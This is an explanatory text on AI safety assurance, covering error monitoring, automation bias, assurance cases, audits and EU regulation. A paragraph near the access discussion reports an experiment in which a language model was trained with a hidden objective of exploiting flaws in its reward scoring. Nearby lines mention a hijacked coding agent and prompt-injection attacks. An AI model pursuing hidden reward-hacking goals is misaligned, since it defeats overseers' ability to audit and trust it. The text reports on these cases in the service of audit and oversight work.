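Correct answers (the ground truth) often arrive late. A hospital may know within days whether a patient had sepsis, but may not learn for years that a scan reader missed a slow-growing tumour. In the meantime, an expert panel can label a sample of scans, though the panel may miss the same tumour.

Operators cannot always find out whether a system's output was correct. Security staff who search only the people a scanner flags will find its false alarms but not its misses. To measure misses, they can send testers through with dummy weapons. Acting on a warning can also hide whether it was correct. If doctors give antibiotics after an alert and the patient stays well, they cannot tell whether the alert was false or the treatment worked.

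### Noticing a rise from 1 to 2 percent

Suppose the appointment agent made errors on 1 percent of requests in testing, and the hospital wants to know if that rises to 2 percent. Staff check a random sample of finished requests and raise an alarm if the number of errors reaches a limit. The binomial formula used for test results gives the chance of an alarm at each error rate:

| Requests checked | Errors that trigger an alarm | Chance of an alarm at 1% | Chance of an alarm at 2% |
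|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5 | 5% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 16 | 5% | 85% |
| 2,000 | 31 | 1% | 94% |

A sample of 200 labelled requests would usually miss the change, because the expected number of errors rises only from two to four. About 1,000 are enough for most purposes. However, if each check has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and the hospital runs one check a month, it has about a 45 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

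Labelling also takes time. If staff label 50 requests a day, they need 20 days to label 1,000. An agent that handles 1,000 requests a day would make about 200 extra errors in those 20 days. Labelling 250 a day would cut the delay to four days and the extra errors to about 40. The hospital can weigh the added staff time against the harm from wrong bookings.

A running total can detect a change sooner than fixed batches. In a cumulative sum chart for this case, each error adds ln(0.02/0.01) ≈ 0.69 to the total, and each correct result subtracts about 0.01, but the total never goes below zero. It tends to fall back toward zero at an error rate of 1 percent and to climb at 2 percent. With an alarm limit of 4, six errors close together trigger the alarm. A higher limit gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change.

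The hospital also has to decide how to respond to an alarm. It could take a larger sample, return to staff approval or shut the system down, for example. There is no standard response for medical AI. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real World Performance of AI Enabled Medical Devices* lists triggers for reassessment among the topics on which the FDA sought advice in September 2025.

### Defects found on the road

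In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 robotaxis because the cars could drive into chains, gates and similar barriers. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, had opened an investigation a year earlier. Waymo knew of 16 such collisions between 2022 and late 2024. None had injured anyone, so Waymo's low injury rate could not have revealed the defect, but sorting collision reports by the type of object hit could have. Waymo had already updated the fleet by the time of the recall, which put the defect and its correction on the public record.

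A second recall shows why a correction needs separate evidence that it works. In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles because their software could allow them to drive past a stopped school bus. The company had updated the software in November, but the school district in Austin, Texas, reported further violations after the update. Much of the evidence came from cameras on the district's buses, which could record a violation whether or not the car's software detected it.

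If the old software had passed one stopped bus in 50, the zero-failure rule would require 150 encounters without a violation to show with 95 percent confidence that a new version was better. Waymo could stage that many on a closed road in a few days, but it would need to vary the buses, lights and road layouts to keep the tests independent.

### What failed in Tempe

Uber relied on a human operator to catch what its software missed. In the Tempe crash, the software never identified the pedestrian as a pedestrian, and it left emergencies that needed hard braking to the operator. It gave no alert when it began its one-second braking delay, and alerted the operator only 0.2 seconds before impact.

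According to the NTSB, while the car was moving, the operator spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The final glance began six seconds before impact and lasted about five seconds. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman. The investigators calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

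Uber had also removed two other safeguards. The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic brakes, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies feared that the two sets of radar would interfere, and the car's brake module could not prioritize competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. Its brakes prevented the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in an independent track test, a car of the same model also avoided the dummy or slowed greatly.

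The other safeguard was a second operator in the car, which Uber dropped about five months before the crash, after a new tablet had made it easier to record events. The remaining operator had to watch the road and use the tablet, and nobody was beside her to notice that she had stopped watching the road.

Cameras in the cars filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber kept records only of checks that found a violation, so nobody could calculate how common violations were. The investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash.

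When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber put two people in each car and installed a camera that alerted operators if they looked away for several seconds. Uber also left Volvo's automatic emergency braking active, after changing the frequency of its own radar and deciding which system had priority.

### Over-reliance on automated advice

The operator's behaviour was an extreme case of a common tendency. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at noticing an automated system's failures when it rarely fails. Improving a model can therefore weaken human supervision. Suppose a model makes 10 errors per 1,000 cases and its supervisor catches 80 percent of them, leaving two uncaught. A better model makes only one error per 1,000 cases, but the supervisor now catches only 30 percent of errors, leaving an average of 0.7 uncaught. The tenfold reduction in the model's errors has reduced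 uncaught errors only about threefold.

Experts also follow bad advice when they are paying attention. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated only 20 percent correctly, and very experienced ones 46 percent.

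Training in AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 doctors on six written cases with advice from a language model. Half of the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. They scored 73 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 percent for the doctors who received only correct advice. No group worked without advice, so part of the gap may come from good advice helping the other doctors. Both experiments also used far more errors than a good system makes, so they show that people accept wrong advice but not how many patients it would harm in practice.

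### When a human check helps

A human check reduces risk when the person has information the model lacks, enough time to use it and the authority to overrule the model. For example, a clerk who approves appointment changes needs to be able to open the patient's message and the clinic's calendar. If the screen shows only the agent's summary and an "approve" button, the clerk can't find errors in the summary. Asking a doctor to record a diagnosis before seeing the model's answer also helps, because the answer can't have influenced that diagnosis.

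The hospital can measure how well clerks catch errors by adding known errors to the queue, with a safeguard that stops them from taking effect. If clerks catch 60 of 100 planted errors, the exact 95 percent confidence interval for their catch rate is about 50 to 70 percent. The safety calculation should use that range rather than assume that a person will catch everything. Finding planted errors may also help clerks stay alert when real ones are rare.

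If nobody can supervise a system reliably, adding a human supervisor mainly changes who is blamed when it fails. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the Tempe crash and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight as contributing factors. Prosecutors declined to charge the company in 2019. In 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She had broken a clear rule, but Uber had given her a task that people are known to do badly and rarely checked how well she did it.

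In December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies published guidance on AI in operational technology. One of its four principles covers human oversight and failsafe mechanisms, and it also warns that staff who depend on AI may lose their manual skills. A power station's plan to switch off a faulty model and return to manual control works only if the operators can still run the plant by hand, so they need regular practice without the model.

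## Assembling the evidence and having it audited

The hospital now has test results, security findings, records from service and a list of hazards. Before its shuttles carry passengers, someone has to decide whether this evidence justifies the risk. An assurance case sets out the evidence as an argument that others can check. In an audit, someone who did not build the system checks it.

### Claims, evidence and doubts

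An assurance case starts with a top claim, such as "the shuttle is acceptably safe on the campus route in daylight without fog or snow". The team divides this into narrower and narrower claims until evidence can settle each one directly. It also writes down its assumptions, because the argument fails wherever they are false. Many engineers draw the result as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols for claims, evidence and the reasoning that connects them.

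A defeater is a doubt that would undermine a claim if it proved true. If the claim is that the detector missed nobody in testing, one defeater is that the reviewers overlooked some misses. Bloomfield and Rushby want assurance cases to be indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would overturn them. They also want reviewers to argue against each case.

If a reviewer is 95 percent sure of each of ten claims and the doubts are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. A long case can therefore look thorough and still leave its top claim weak.

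### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) illustrate it with a car that has to recognise stop signs. Each stage produces evidence and a piece of the argument, and the team may have to return to an earlier stage if it finds a problem.

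| Stage | What the team has to show | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | What the component must do to keep the system safe | Detect a sign in 95 percent of video frames within 80 metres, report a false one in under 1 percent of frames, and place signs to within 1.2 metres |
| 2. Requirements | What the model must achieve | A mean average precision of at least 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, light, damage and obstruction |
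| 3. Data | That the data suit the requirements | UK signs, images like those from the car's camera, accurate labels, and every workable combination of conditions |
| 4. Training | That the design choices were sound | Adapt a model from an autonomous truck, log each decision, and balance misses against false detections |
| 5. Verification | That the model works on data its developers have not used | Test with extreme conditions, and find how much fog makes it fail |
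| 6. Deployment | That it still works inside the vehicle | Repeat the tests after compressing the model for the car's computer, then monitor it in use |

Mean average precision is a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many signs a detector finds, how many of its detections are real and how well it locates them. Stage 2 has to show that a model with this score also meets the requirements from stage 1, but the example does not show this. A detector that finds 90 percent of signs and makes no false detections can score 0.90, but it fails the requirement to detect signs in 95 percent of frames.

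That requirement is also ambiguous. At 30 mph a car covers 80 metres in about six seconds, or 180 frames at 30 frames a second. If the 95 percent applies to each sign, the detector may miss the sign in nine of those frames, which should leave plenty of time to brake. But if testers pool the frames from all signs, a detector could pass while missing one sign in 20 completely.

The data have weak points too. The images come from Germany, so the team removes signs that do not exist on British roads, but many of the remaining signs are on the wrong side of the road for Britain because Germans drive on the right. The images also come from a different camera, and the team adds artificial rain because it has too few pictures of heavy rain. Each of these choices may be reasonable, but each needs its own evidence. Covering all 1,728 combinations of conditions with even 20 images each would take about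 35,000 images, although some combinations cannot occur.

A careful reviewer would also notice that the requirement concerns partly hidden stop signs, while the evidence for accurate labels is that staff learned to label partly hidden vehicles. This is probably a slip in an illustration, but in a real case it would leave the claim about sign labels unsupported.

Teams have applied AMLAS to real products, including a wildfire alert system and software that helps diagnose prostate cancer. Clinical use revealed that the cancer software could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The designers had not listed this hazard, so the team had to revise its hazard analysis. These applications show that the method is workable, but not whether it prevents accidents. Paterson and colleagues still regard the choice of precise safety metrics as an open question.

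### A small case for the shuttle

Suppose the hospital has built the fence and installed the radar brake. By the earlier calculation, the detector may then miss one pedestrian in 100. The claim is that missed pedestrians will cause no more than one serious injury in 10 million operating hours, and the case might look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttles encounter a pedestrian no more than once in 1,000 hours | Four encounters in 4,500 hours with a driver on board | The true rate could be twice as high by chance |
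| The detector misses no more than one person in 100 | No misses in 300 staged encounters | Volunteers may move more predictably than patients |
| The radar brake prevents 99 percent of the injuries that misses would cause | It stopped for 300 dummies out of 300 | The detector found all of those dummies too |
| The shuttle runs only in its operating conditions | Tests of the clock, satellite receiver and fog detector | Thin fog may look like clear air |

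The radar claim is the weakest. The test shows that the brake rarely fails in general, but the shuttle needs it only when the detector has missed someone, and the test included no such encounters. If the brake fails in 20 percent of those encounters rather than 1 percent, the detector can miss at most one person in 2,000. The team would then need 6,000 staged encounters without a miss instead of 300.

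To strengthen this claim, the team can stage difficult encounters until the detector has missed 60 people or dummies, then check what the radar did each time. If the brake worked in all 60, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3/60, or 5 percent. The detector would then need a miss rate of at most one in 500, and showing that takes 1,500 encounters without a miss. The detector and the brake had each passed in separate test reports, and nobody would have noticed from those reports that the tests left out the encounters that matter most.

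### Whether trust requires understanding

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that evidence of this kind cannot be enough for the most critical systems unless engineers also understand the design. Testing alone cannot show a failure rate as low as one per billion hours. With conventional software, the remaining confidence comes from examining how the system works. Engineers show that the specification meets the safety requirements, that the code meets the specification, and that anything else in the code does no harm.

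Suppose this work makes them 95 percent confident that the system contains no faults at all. A period of testing then tells them much more about the future. Let θ be their confidence that there are no faults, and let x be the chance that a faulty system would have passed the test. If the system has run without failure, the chance that it will run ten times as long again is

[θ + (1 − θ)x¹¹] / [θ + (1 − θ)x]

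Nobody knows x, so a cautious assessor uses the value that gives the lowest result. The chance is then at least 96 percent if θ is 95 percent, and about 60 percent if θ is 50 percent. An observer who knows nothing about the design and treats every failure rate as equally likely gets only 9 percent. When θ is 95 percent, nearly all the confidence comes from the engineers' understanding, because that θ guarantees a 95 percent chance before the test begins.

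Engineers can't take this step with learned components. Nobody can write a complete specification of a pedestrian or understand a network by reading its parameters, and engineers know that the network makes errors. Their confidence that it has no faults is therefore zero, so the formula provides no guarantee. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the safety claim should rest on simpler, understandable parts around the learned component.

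The opposing view is that a long record of good results can justify trust in something nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone explained how it works. Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers over hundreds of millions of miles, a comparison that doesn't require interpreting the cars' neural networks.

Experience can also build up in steps, which is called bootstrapping. An aircraft type may have to avoid catastrophe for a billion hours over its life, but the first few aircraft might fly only 100,000 hours in their first year. The makers need confidence about that year before it starts, and can then use its record to support a claim about the next. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this approach when engineers already have strong confidence in a system because of how it was designed. They calculate that 10,000 hours of testing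 could then be enough for the first year.

Phil Koopman objects to bootstrapping from tests and experience alone because the earliest passengers bear the most risk, travelling when there is the least evidence of safety. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that bootstrapping is ethical if the risk is already tolerable in the first year and later experience only lowers the estimated risk. The first condition is harder to establish for a learned component without a strong backup.

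The choice between these views depends mostly on how rare failures must be. Bloomfield and Rushby call a failure rate of one in 1,000 weak assurance, one in a million modest and one in a billion strong. The operating record of a large fleet with stable software can demonstrate modest rates, regardless of how the model works internally. No fleet can demonstrate a rate of one in a billion within a useful time, and neither can a power station that is the only one of its design. Each update also makes earlier operating experience much weaker evidence.

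When no conventional backup can perform a task, such as detecting other road users from a car, designers have to use both simpler components and statistical evidence about the learned ones.

### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in flight, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot air duct. The manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had prepared a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005.

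The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate. His review, published in 2009, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and treated the work as a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems left about 40 percent of the hazards open and about 30 percent unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without reading BAE's reports. The documents covered the compartment where the fire probably began but understated the danger.

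Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks people who have to argue that any system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She thinks they should look for ways the system could be unsafe.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them short and easy to understand, and he suggested calling them "risk cases" to discourage people from assuming safety. Supporters of assurance cases add that the team should record every defeater and give someone the job of attacking the argument. Someone would still have had to read the reports for either reform to help much on the Nimrod.

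A case can also go out of date when the system changes and nobody updates the documents. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, recommend attaching a safety performance indicator to each important claim. For example, if a detector loses a person for five frames in a row, an alarm goes off and the team has to investigate, because the claim about misses may be false.

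Xiaofei Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* goes further with a prototype that stores each claim in a form software can check. The software ties the claim to one exact version of the model and blocks a release if required evidence is missing. This could catch a test report for last month's model, but people still have to judge whether the evidence fits the claim, because the software could not detect that German road scenes are poor evidence for British roads.

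### How an audit runs

Suppose the hospital wants an audit of its appointment agent. The hospital and the auditor first agree on the scope, which should name the version, the use and the parts of the system that the auditor will examine. They also agree on criteria, such as an error rate below 2 percent and no access to other patients' records. The auditor needs these in writing before the tests begin.

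A narrow scope can make an audit nearly worthless. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse sold breast implants that contained industrial silicone. The German certification company TÜV Rheinland had approved the manufacturer's quality system and visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice. It never inspected the implants or the business records. In 2017 the European Court of Justice held that the law at the time did not generally require certifiers to do either, unless they had evidence that something was wrong.

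The auditor then obtains access, runs tests and checks the hospital's own evidence. Suppose staff reviewed 1,000 requests and found ten errors, a rate of 1 percent. The auditor confirms the ten, then rechecks a random 200 of the 990 requests that staff had marked as correct, and finds four more errors. That is 2 percent, which suggests that staff overlooked about 20 errors in all:

(10 + 20) / 1,000 = 3 percent

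The agent therefore probably fails the criterion. The exact interval for four errors in 200 puts the total rate between about 1.5 and 6 percent, so the auditor should recheck more requests before reporting a definite failure.

The report should state each finding along with its evidence, its severity and the criterion it concerns. The hospital may correct factual mistakes in the report but not rewrite its conclusions. After the hospital fixes a problem, the auditor tests the fix with new cases.

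Publishing a summary of the audit lets other buyers learn from it. The summary should give the system version, the audit's scope and criteria, the auditor's access, any unresolved findings, and who paid. The auditor can hold back details that would help an attacker until the hospital has fixed the weakness. If a certificate includes none of this information, a buyer can't tell from it what was audited or by what standard.

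### Who commissions the audit

Auditors may work for the developer, for a customer or for neither.

| Type of audit | Who does it | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | A separate team at the developer | Can see everything and start before release | Managers can overrule or ignore it |
| Customer-commissioned | A firm the buyer hires | Tests the buyer's own use | Sees only what the seller's contract allows |
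| Independent | A regulator, or researchers with no stake in the result | Can publish unwelcome findings | May have little access unless the law provides it |

These types of audit work best together. An internal team can find mislabelled training images early, when they are easy to fix. A customer can discover that a product does not suit its patients. The Michigan study of Epic's sepsis model had features of both an independent and a customer audit, because the researchers worked at a hospital that used the product and published their results although Epic disputed them.

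A company that hires its own outside tester gets something between an internal and an independent audit. Anthropic did this for its coding agent, and all 720 attacks in the commissioned test failed, but a researcher with no contract later hijacked the agent. The test's limits came from its design, and having an outside firm run it could not remove them.

### What auditors need to see

An auditor with query access can send inputs to a system and see its outputs, which is enough to measure error rates, compare groups of users, check consistency and try many attacks. The Michigan team needed only the scores from Epic's model and reliable records of which patients had sepsis to show that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases.

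In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that query access is not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor with the model's parameters can calculate which small changes to an input will alter the output most, which makes the search for attacks far more efficient. The auditor can also retrain a copy to check for hidden dangerous abilities, or study the internal signals that lead to an answer. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have information from outside the model, such as the training data, development records and the company's own test results.

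| Access | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Queries only | Error rates, weak groups, inconsistent answers, some successful attacks |
| Parameters and internal signals | Stronger attacks, abilities that ordinary prompts do not bring out, some hidden causes of behaviour |
| Training data and records | Wrong labels, test items in the training set, possible poisoning, discarded results |
| Staff interviews and site visits | Ignored warnings, pressure to release, safeguards that exist only on paper |

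A 2025 experiment at Anthropic supports part of this argument. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model with the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the scoring system that had guided its training. Four teams tried to identify this objective without being told it. The three teams with the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. One failure is weak evidence about query access in general, and because the fourth team lacked both the parameters and the data, the result doesn't show which mattered more.

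More access does not guarantee a better audit. When Nasr and colleagues tested prompt-injection defences, human attackers who could only send queries beat an automated search. Nobody can yet interpret a large network well enough to rule out a backdoor, even with every parameter available.

Some of the most important evidence is outside the model. Uber had dropped the second operator from its test cars, and supervisors rarely reviewed the video of the remaining operator. An auditor could have learned both facts by interviewing staff and asking for the review records, but not by running the model on any number of test images.

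Companies worry that giving auditors wide access will expose trade secrets, patients' data or the model itself. Auditors can reduce this risk by working on the company's premises, or through software that runs their tests on the model without letting them copy it. The company should not choose the tests in either case.

### Pay, independence and competence

Auditors who depend on a company for future work have a reason to please it. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested how much this matters, using 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. The plants normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution, and those firms often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher.

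For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had someone repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution. The result shows that auditors' honesty depends on how the system is organised, but because the researchers changed several things together, it does not show how much the source of the pay mattered by itself. AI audits could copy all of these changes.

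An independent auditor is useful only if they are also competent. An auditor of the shuttle needs to understand machine learning, braking systems and how patients move around a hospital, and few people know all three. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, partly addresses this problem with codes for the kinds of AI that an outside assessor may examine. There are separate codes for systems that process images, for generative AI and for emerging types such as agents. An assessor approved only for structured data cannot use that approval to certify an agent.

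A buyer can make similar checks before hiring an auditor. It can ask for the names and experience of the people who will do the work, an earlier audit report, and a list of the auditor's other business with the seller. Paying the auditor in full whatever the result removes one reason for it to please the client, although the hope of repeat work remains.

### What European law requires

The AI Act is binding law, but its main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. A 2026 regulation postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The duties require providers to manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical documents and logs, provide for human oversight, and have a quality management system. Systems must also be suitably accurate, robust and secure.

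The new date is 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists by purpose, such as safety components in electricity and water supply. For AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as medical devices and lifts, it is 2 August 2028. A system on the market before the relevant date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. If a public authority is meant to use it, it must comply by August 2030. Sellers therefore have an incentive to release products before the relevant date and avoid significant design changes afterwards.

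The European Union's 2026 regulation also changed the definition of a safety component to one that is meant to prevent or reduce a danger, or one whose failure endangers people or property. Software purely for convenience or efficiency does not count unless its failure would be dangerous. The shuttle's detector clearly meets the definition. An agent that only books routine appointments probably does not, though one that decides which emergency patients get priority falls under another part of the Act.

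For most high-risk uses on the Act's list, including safety components in power supply, the provider checks its own compliance without an outside audit. Biometric systems may need checking by a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. Medical devices that already need a notified body will have the AI requirements checked in the same procedure.

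Notified bodies have more access than most private auditors. Locherer and colleagues describe powers to examine the datasets, demand further evidence and tests, and obtain access to the model. They may ask for the model's parameters only after other reasonable methods have proved insufficient. If the training data do not meet the requirements, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again.

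Companies that adapt another firm's AI for a high-risk use also gain a right to information. The original provider must give them documents, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing. It can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A hospital should look for such a statement before building on a general-purpose model.

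Vehicles and aircraft come mainly under their own laws, and only a few articles of the AI Act apply to them directly. The EU's rules for automated vehicles already require the approval authority to assess the driving system's safety and audit the manufacturer's safety management. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that future aviation rules must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account.

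The 2026 regulation moved machinery into the same group as vehicles and aircraft. The European Commission has to add AI requirements to machinery law, and they should apply by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation itself applies earlier, from 20 January 2027. According to Locherer and colleagues, it requires a notified body to assess safety components that use machine learning. Factory robots may therefore have to undergo outside assessment before the AI Act requires even a self-check of power stations' software.

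### Standards and voluntary commitments

Standards are usually voluntary, but the law can give them legal effect. A provider that follows a harmonised standard (one whose reference the EU has published for this purpose) is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had completed one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management. A provider that follows it is not thereby presumed to have an accurate or robust model.

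| Rule or standard | What it covers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Listed uses and regulated products | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Learned safety components in machines | Binding from 20 January 2027 |
| EU automated-vehicle rules | Fully automated vehicles | Binding now |
| US medical device law | Devices that need FDA authorisation | Binding now |
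| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Learned components in aviation | Draft |
| ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 | AI in road vehicles; autonomous products | Published and voluntary |
| White House accord | Six AI companies | Voluntary, with first deadlines on 31 December 2026 |

The aviation standard is still in draft, so there is no agreed method for certifying aircraft with learned components, and each applicant has to work out with the regulator what evidence is sufficient. For road vehicles, both ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 require an assurance argument from any company that claims to follow them. US car makers certify their own compliance with federal safety standards, so no federal official has to approve such an argument before a driverless car goes on sale.

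The White House accord is newer and looser. On 3 December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic set dates for commitments they had made in September. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and engage outside auditors by 31 December. By then they will also announce a process for internal controls, including controls to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance by the same date.

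Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor. The hospital should therefore ask any of the six companies for the auditor's scope, access and findings, and should not treat the hiring as evidence about its own appointment agent.

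### Objections to mandatory audits

One serious objection is that, without agreed standards for measuring robustness, a law that requires an audit of it may produce little but documents. Locherer and colleagues, who favour assurance arguments, say that notified bodies have no accepted, systematic approach to learned components comparable to the one for conventional software. This is a good reason to start with requirements that an auditor can check now, such as whether the test images are independent of the training data and whether the provider recorded its failures. It does less to justify having no requirements, because buyers would then have to rely on the seller's word for those facts too.

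Cost is another objection. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 changes are more cosmetic than real and mainly buy time. Fixed costs fall hardest on small companies. An audit that costs $200,000 adds $40 to the price of each copy if the company sells 5,000, but $4,000 if it sells 50. The EU lets smaller companies use a simplified form for their technical documents, but this does not make a clinical test cheaper. Regulators could limit the burden by requiring outside audits only where a failure could kill people or where many customers depend on the same product.

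There may also be too few competent auditors. Locherer and colleagues cite a warning that there may not be enough notified bodies for learned safety components. A shortage could keep useful products off the market for months and tempt authorities to approve weak auditors. Postponing the duties gives time to train more auditors, if someone pays for the training before the demand arrives.

Developers object that audits are too slow for software that changes every week, and a full audit of every release would be impractical. Auditors can instead use an approach like medicine's change control plans. They approve the tests and limits in advance, check periodically that the company applies them, and carry out another full audit when a change goes beyond the plan.

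The best-supported objection to mandatory audits is that they create false confidence. The Nimrod had an independent adviser and the breast implants had a certificate, and in both cases the outsider's approval made it easier for others to stop asking questions. Both outsiders had failed to examine what mattered, so the remedy is to specify what an auditor must examine. A rule could require auditors to choose their own test cases, make some unannounced visits and publish what they did not check.

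## Stating what the model can and cannot reliably do

Most people who depend on a system never see an audit of it. They rely on its maker's claims about what it can do, whether in a contract, an advertisement or the product's name. Its designers therefore have a duty to be realistic about what it can do, even when someone else in the company writes the advertisement.

Buyers usually can't check a seller's claims about what a model can do. A school that wants a weapons scanner has no dummy guns to test it with and no record of the seller's trials. The scanner's designers know which version did well, at which setting, and which results the company left out.

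The harm also tends to fall on people who didn't buy the system. A pedestrian hit by a shuttle never saw the brochure and can't punish the seller by taking business elsewhere.

False confidence also does damage when it leads people to remove other safeguards. Suppose guards with metal detectors find 80 of every 100 knives. A school replaces them with a scanner because the seller says it finds every knife, but it finds only 60. The number of knives that get through rises from 20 to 40. If the school had known the true figure, it might have kept the guards and added the scanner. If the guards and the scanner miss knives independently, only 8 would get through (0.2 × 0.4 × 100).

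The duty covers claims that other people will act on. A researcher may still hope that a method will work and ask for funding to test it, as long as they admit that nobody knows yet whether it does.

### Parnas on missile defence

In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), David Parnas explained why he had resigned that June from a panel advising the US government on computing for missile defence. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) grew out of President Reagan's 1983 request that scientists find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Its software would have to detect an attack, tell warheads from decoys, direct the weapons and check which targets they had destroyed. Parnas had spent more than 20 years on software research, including more than eight on software for military aircraft, and did not object to defence work in general.

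His argument starts from a difference between software and most other engineering. In an analog device such as an amplifier, a small change in input causes a small change in output, so engineers can test some cases and trust the ones in between. Software has a vast number of possible states, and a small change in input can cause a large change in output, so passing one test is weak evidence about similar cases.

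Programmers rely on trial and error. They release a program once they are finding new faults slowly enough, and they keep repairing it in use. Parnas describes programmers flying out to Navy ships by helicopter and leaving debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. This approach would not work for a missile shield, because nobody could stage a realistic nuclear attack to test it and the war would be over too quickly for repairs. The enemy could also use new decoys and destroy part of the computer network during the attack.

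He thought mathematical proof could not fill the gap. The proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, and a proof shows only that a program meets its specification. Nobody could write a trustworthy specification for missile defence, because it depended on weapons the enemy had not yet revealed.

He expected no help from AI either. He most distrusted AI built from rules copied from human experts, with programmers adding another rule after each failure. He doubted that any human was an expert at telling warheads from decoys in flight. He concluded that even if the shield worked, nobody would have good grounds to believe it did.

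Parnas also raised the question of honesty. Some people had told him they knew the software was impossible but wanted the programme to continue because it might fund good research. He pointed out that Americans were paying for the programme in the hope of getting a shield, and that every member of the panel stood to profit if it continued.

### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", drafted a reply within weeks. In *Computing for SDI* (1985), he wrote that the critics were "speaking beyond their competence" to support a political cause. He argued that no principle of computer science limits the size of a program that people can make reliable, and that nobody could know what the software required before choosing the sensors and weapons. He also argued that engineers could test the software in simulated battles harsher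 than a real one and prove parts of it correct.

McCarthy's best example was AT&T's program for electronic telephone switching. It had about 10 million instructions, the number a government panel expected SDI to need, and it worked when the company turned it on, although nobody had tested it from end to end. McCarthy added that a shield did not have to be perfect to deter an attack.

McCarthy was right that no theorem ruled out the system, and Parnas went further than he could prove when he said that nobody could build it. But Parnas's claim about evidence was better supported, and most of the reply doesn't refute it. However harsh a simulated battle is, it includes only the decoys and tactics its designers have thought of. If nobody knew the requirements, nobody could promise that the system would meet them. The telephone network differed in that no enemy was trying to defeat it and AT&T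 could repair it after a failure.

The argument about deterrence is stronger because it makes a more modest claim. A shield that stops 90 of 100 missiles does not make them obsolete, but it might make an attacker hesitate. But every interceptor would depend on the same software, so a fault could let every missile through. Without a realistic test, nobody could tell whether "ninety percent effective" meant that ten missiles in every hundred would get through or that all of them would get through one time in ten.

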